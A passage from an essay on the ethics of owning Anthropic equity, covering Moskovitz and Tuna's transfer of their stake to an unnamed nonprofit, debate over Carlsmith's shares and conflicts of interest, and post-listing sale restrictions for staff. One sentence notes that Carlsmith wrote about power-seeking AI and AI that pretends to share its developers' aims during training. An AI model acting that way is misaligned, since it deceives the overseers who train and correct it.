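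In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, said they did it so that neither would personally profit from selling the stock on the public market. He declined to name the nonprofit. The newspaper called the transfer unusual and reported that the stake would now be worth billions.

The timing of the transfer gives Moskovitz and Tuna a good answer to the charge that they are getting rich from the danger. A year later, in February 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, as Transformer noted, and the listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. If the nonprofit kept the shares, it got the benefit of that rise. Someone who has only promised to give can change his mind as the price rises, but Moskovitz and Tuna presumably can't take the stake back.

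The couple don't have the same answer to the charge of complicity. Their money helped pay for Anthropic's early work, and giving away the shares four years later didn't change that. If Sandbu is right that a lab acts on behalf of its owners, Anthropic stopped acting for the couple and began acting for the nonprofit when the shares changed hands. But that makes little difference if they control the nonprofit.

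The transfer doesn't withdraw their endorsement either. They backed the company when it was new, and anyone who joined partly because investors with their reputation had backed it has already joined. Moskovitz's public call for Anthropic and its rivals to slow down does more to correct the impression that he endorses the company, and he could have made it while he still owned the shares.

Because Levine wouldn't name the nonprofit, outsiders can't tell who runs it, whether it still owns the shares, or whether it will spend the money on AI safety. The couple may have good reasons for privacy, since a named nonprofit with billions to spend would get an enormous number of applications. But if they want to say that the profits pay for prevention, people will need to know where the money goes.

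### The argument over Carlsmith's equity

Carlsmith spent years at Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about AI that seeks power and AI that might pretend to share its developers' aims during training, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. When he left to work on Claude's character at Anthropic, he took equity in the company. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would keep his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares fall. He also disclosed that he already owned publicly traded shares with exposure to AI. Even so, he saw "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

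The reader who questioned his equity thought he shouldn't take that risk while evaluating Claude, and would have liked people in such jobs to sell their other AI shares too. But the reader worried most about these people holding shares in their own company, because they have much more influence over its value.

Carlsmith replied that he largely agreed about the problem. He said equity could bias his judgement without his noticing, and it could give him a financial reason to want the wrong outcome, since shareholders might lose a fortune if their lab dropped out of the race. He took the equity anyway because the sum was too large to turn down casually. He guessed that many people in effective altruism should be glad that some Anthropic staff had accepted equity, depending on how much they gave away and to whom.

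Carlsmith was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. Equity is a large part of pay at AI labs. If only safety researchers felt obliged to refuse it, a good researcher who cared about both safety and money would have a reason to build more powerful models instead. This is a fair objection to pressuring individuals to refuse equity. It doesn't apply if the lab pays its safety staff the same total in cash, an option Carlsmith raised, so it is an argument for labs to offer cash instead.

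The employee with the binding pledge was less worried. They couldn't recall thinking about their shares while urging Anthropic to do something costly, and they thought that friends, status and living in Berkeley or San Francisco distort people's judgement far more than equity does. Somebody pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe their account. They may be right about the influence of friends, status and location, but someone who already has one strong source of bias has more reason to avoid adding another.

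Carlsmith's critic made the most persuasive point, which is that people are so bad at measuring the risk from AI that it will rarely be obvious when a decision puts humanity's survival at stake. Even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are that unclear. Anthropic seems to accept something similar about its own board. A trust can elect most of the directors, and Anthropic told investors that the trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested". The same reasoning seems to apply to the few employees whose judgement could stop a release.

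Someone who thinks Anthropic is reckless will find the argument about equity a little beside the point. If Carlsmith gave up all his shares, he would have less to gain and his warnings would be easier to trust, but he would still be helping to make Claude.

### Holders who can't sell yet

Companies usually stop insiders from selling most of their shares straight after a listing. Canelakes reported that Anthropic's founders may have to wait up to 365 days from 18 November, though they can sell some shares after about 180. Most other holders must wait up to 180 days, or possibly less if the company reports its first-quarter results before then. Many employees also can't give their shares away during the wait.

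According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), employees, former employees and insiders other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that the limit was a tenth of the group's restricted holdings. More restricted shares can be sold from 15 December and from three dates in January and February, and another 1.7 billion soon after the annual results. It isn't yet known how many shares staff sold on the first day.

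Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in 2022 because she thought it was careful, and changed her mind this December. She can't sell most of her shares until spring, so she isn't to blame for owning them until then, and owning them gives the lab nothing in the meantime. Langtry would probably say that the lab still acts on her behalf, but under his milder rule she could distance herself, for example by announcing that she will sell as soon as she can and signing a binding pledge to give away the proceeds.

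An engineer who changed her mind in January 2026 has less of an excuse, because the company let staff sell shares the following month. If she was eligible and kept $1 million of shares because she expected them to rise, they could have been worth as much as $3.9 million at the listing. She can't sell most of them now, but she chose to pursue the extra $2.9 million. Selling didn't always end a person's stake in the company, either. The employee with the binding pledge believed that many colleagues had used money from earlier sales to exercise more of their stock options so they could donate more later.

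The sale restrictions also don't force anyone to keep working at the lab. An employee who resigns normally keeps the shares that have vested, meaning those she has earned by staying long enough, and loses the rest. So a researcher who thinks her lab is reckless but stays several more months to collect more shares can't blame the restrictions for the extra work she does for the lab.
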